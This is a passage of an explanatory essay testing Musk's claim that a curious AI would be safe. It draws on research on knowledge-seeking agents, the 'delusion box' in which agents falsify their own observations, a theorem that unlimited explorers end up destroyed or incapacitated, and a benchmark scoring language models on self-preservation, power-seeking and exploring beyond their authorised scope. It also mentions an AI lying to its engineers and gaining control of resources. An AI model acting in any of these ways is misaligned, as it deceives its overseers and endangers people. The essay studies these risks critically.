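Orseau defined three versions of the agent, which *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) sets side by side. The Square agent values an observation at $-\xi(x)$ and the Shannon agent at $-\log\xi(x)$, so both look for observations they thought improbable. The Kullback–Leibler agent values an observation by how far it moves the agent's beliefs:

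$$\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid x)\,\log_2\frac{w(\nu\mid x)}{w_\nu}$$

The Shannon agent is rewarded for surprise and the Kullback–Leibler agent for information gain, so their rewards are equal in a world without chance but differ where there is chance. The Shannon agent receives 8 bits from the people with the coins every morning forever, while the Kullback–Leibler agent receives nothing once it knows that they are tossing fair coins.

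The Kullback–Leibler agent is therefore the best theoretical model of what Musk wants, but its curiosity runs out. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) notes that an agent whose starting beliefs have finite entropy has only a finite amount of information to gain. With eight equally likely hypotheses, for example, it can expect to gain at most 3 bits over its lifetime, and after that it has nothing left to learn from people.

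A defender of Musk's proposal can fairly reply that the ideal agent has unlimited computing power. A real AI could know every law of physics and still have to watch people to find out what they will do, so its interest in them could last much longer. But the better it gets at simulating people, the less it needs to watch them. On this account, curiosity protects people least from the most capable AI, which is the one Musk is worried about. A knowledge-seeker also needs matter and energy for instruments such as telescopes and particle accelerators, so it has the same practical reasons to gain control as the ideal reward-maximiser that Hayashi and Takahashi describe.

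### An agent that can fool itself

Step 4, the claim that a curious AI would seek the truth, has much better theoretical support. Ring and Orseau (2011) tested it in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* with a thought experiment that gave several idealised agents a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it.

| Agent | What it wants | What it does with the box |
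|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | A high reward signal | Shows itself the highest reward |
| Goal-seeker | Observations that count as reaching its goal | Shows itself those observations |
| Prediction-seeker | Correct forecasts | Shows itself something easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeker | Information about its world | Has no reason to falsify anything |

The first three agents seek observations with some property, and the box can supply those observations more reliably than the world can. A language model rewarded for its own confidence is in a similar position to the prediction-seeker. Once the box gives the reinforcement learner the highest possible reward, only the agent's own destruction can lower that reward, so it behaves like an agent whose sole task is to survive.

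The knowledge-seeker, by contrast, gains nothing from the box, because the box can't add information about the world. Suppose a camera could show any of four equally likely scenes, each of which would confirm a different hypothesis. Seeing the real picture earns the agent 2 bits. If the box replaces every picture with a sunset, the agent learns nothing and earns zero. If the box swaps the four pictures in a way the agent knows, the agent can work out the real one and still earns 2 bits.

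This result depends on the formula and on what the box can do. The Shannon agent would get more reward from a box that produced truly random pictures than from a world it had mostly figured out, but the Kullback–Leibler agent would still ignore the box.

The result also covers only what the agent lets itself believe. An agent that insists on accurate observations can still lie to other people. Patel pointed out to Musk that an AI could lie to its engineers and still be right about physics. Musk answered that people already fool each other constantly, which is true but doesn't help his case. Patel also mentioned scientists who made real discoveries while working for the Nazis and the Soviet Union. Musk replied that they couldn't escape those systems and didn't necessarily believe in them. Even so, their concern for truth in physics didn't stop them from building what those governments wanted.

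### Trying everything at least once more

A knowledge-seeker has to act to get its observations, and some actions can't be undone. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this difficulty by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter dropped this assumption and asked what happens to an agent that explores enough to do well everywhere.

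Here, an agent does "well" if it is strongly asymptotically optimal. This means that in every world a computer program could describe, its expected reward eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best it could achieve from its present position. The standard is fairly modest, since an agent that has fallen into a pit meets it by doing as well as any agent could in the pit.

Their theorem says that for such an agent, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some point, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause it with more than a negligible chance. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning unable to destroy itself. For a capable agent in the real world, this would be a huge loss of ability. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a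 mental hospital, where even a pen gives a patient the capacity for self-destruction.

The proof has two parts. Suppose the agent stops trying some course of action, such as jumping off a high cliff, even though it keeps getting the chance. Everything it has seen so far is also consistent with a world in which one more jump leads to the highest reward for ever. A program could describe that world, so an agent with this guarantee isn't allowed to ignore it. It therefore has to go on trying every course of action, again and again, as long as the opportunity keeps coming up. If each attempt has a chance of at least ε of causing the event, then

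$$\Pr(\text{no event after } n \text{ attempts})\le(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With ε at 1%, the agent has at most a 37% chance of getting through 100 attempts and less than a 1% chance of getting through 500. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from somewhere high enough. He never tried it, so he never found out whether he was missing something wonderful.

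The theorem assumes that the real world offers no way to get nearly the highest reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. Existing agents with the guarantee keep exploring even without that assumption. One of them, Inq, explores as a knowledge-seeker would, most readily where it expects to learn the most. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), which introduced Inq, describes it as an agent that "gets distracted from reward maximization by its inquisitiveness".

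Cohen and colleagues concentrate on the agent's destruction, but the theorem holds for any event that the agent's history of observations would reveal, including the destruction of the people around it. Either those people are eventually destroyed, or the agent eventually loses the ability to destroy them. The second outcome would be fine for people, but somebody would probably have to arrange it by restricting the agent, and Musk thinks that won't be possible.

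The theorem rules out unlimited curiosity in a world where some mistakes are permanent, but there are good reasons not to read it as a forecast. It sets no deadline, so it would hold even if the outcome took a billion years. It covers agents that explore in order to earn reward in every possible world, and Musk hasn't asked for that guarantee. An AI can be very curious and still refuse to risk mistakes it can't undo.

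AIXI, the ideal reinforcement learner, lacks the guarantee, and Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable. In their example, a similar agent chooses between a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and a doubtful one that gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. There is a 50% chance that the date never comes. At the start, trying the doubtful action once has an expected value of about 0.59, so the agent tries it. If it tries at step 100 and still gets no reward, the chance that the action will never give one has risen to 99%. Another try then has an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying it.

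They propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a person. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next actions. Over time it defers to the mentor less often, and in the long run it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. In a simple simulated world where mistakes could be irreversible, Mentee did better than its mentor and the agents with the stronger guarantee. However, it may never discover something wonderful that the mentor was too cautious to try. It also relies on the mentor to avoid disasters, and people may not know what is dangerous in a situation nobody has been in before.

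Mentee uses curiosity to decide when to ask a person, who then decides what to try. This is nearly the reverse of Musk's plan, which depends on curiosity because people have lost control. Alexander similarly argues that developers can tell an AI that follows orders to be curious, and tell it to stop if it starts dissecting people, but that if they make it curious first, they may not be able to reverse that choice.

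### Curiosity in present language models

Safety researchers have also begun to measure curiosity in language models as a warning sign. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists curiosity as one of five "misaligned motives", along with self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, and sycophancy. It defines curiosity as a drive to explore beyond the assigned task or authorised scope.

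The curiosity score, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the average of a model's scores on two tasks. In the first, the model receives 200 ambiguous requests, and its score is the share it responds to with a clarifying question. In the second, it answers 150 multiple-choice questions in which exploring something unknown would reduce safety, and its score is the share in which it chooses to explore. A higher curiosity score counts as a greater risk.

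Huang and colleagues tested 13 models, all older than the leading models of late 2026. Five were versions of Alibaba's Qwen. The others were MiniMax-M2.5, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers chart each model's curiosity score without giving the number, and describe curiosity as "generally lower" than the other motives. Many models scored around 0.5 or higher for sycophancy and for favouring AI. In a later experiment, the researchers retrained Qwen3.5-27B on every motive where it had scored above 0.3. They left curiosity out, so that model's curiosity score was at most 0.3.

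In three Qwen models, switching on step-by-step reasoning raised the average of the five motives by 18% to 33%. The researchers don't say how much of this increase came from curiosity.

The combined score is hard to interpret because the first task mostly rewards models for acting on unclear requests without asking questions. If you ask an assistant to book a table in Cambridge, you probably want it to ask whether you mean the one in England. A careful assistant that asks for clarification on 60% of unclear requests and never chooses dangerous exploration gets a curiosity score of 0.30, the same as an alarming one that never asks and chooses dangerous exploration 60% of the time. The second task better measures curiosity that exceeds its limits, though choosing an option in a questionnaire is very different from carrying it out.

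Neither task shows that a model has a self-generated reward. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it answers questions, and nothing in the tests rewards it for what it finds out. It could have learned to choose exploration in at least three ways. It could have picked up the habit from human writing, which has many characters who explore what they were told to leave alone. The people who rated its answers during training could have preferred answers that showed interest. Or its developers could have used a curiosity bonus in training, and the habit could have outlasted the bonus. In that third case, the behaviour would have come from a self-generated reward, even though the finished model no longer receives it.

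A better test would track how a model's interest changes. An agent that still seeks learning progress should leave a topic once it has learned it, and should leave a source of noise too. A tester could give a model a mastered puzzle, a random one and a learnable one, and record how it divides its time as it improves. Even this wouldn't be conclusive, because a model that imitates curious people might also leave the random puzzle. The agents on the simulated island had a file saying they were curious and easily bored, and they explored for hours without any formula for curiosity. The surest evidence is a record of how the developer trained the model.

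If Grok is curious, it will quite possibly be curious in the way characters in human writing are. For Musk's purposes, that might be better than curiosity defined by a formula. Curious characters mostly don't harm people to satisfy their curiosity, and a model that learned curiosity from them may also have learned some of their scruples. But its curiosity would then be safe only because of those scruples. Musk seems to partly accept this, since he said on the podcast that he would remind Grok that humanity is its "daddy" and that it mustn't forget to expand human consciousness. A curious AI would hardly need that instruction if curiosity were enough to make it safe.
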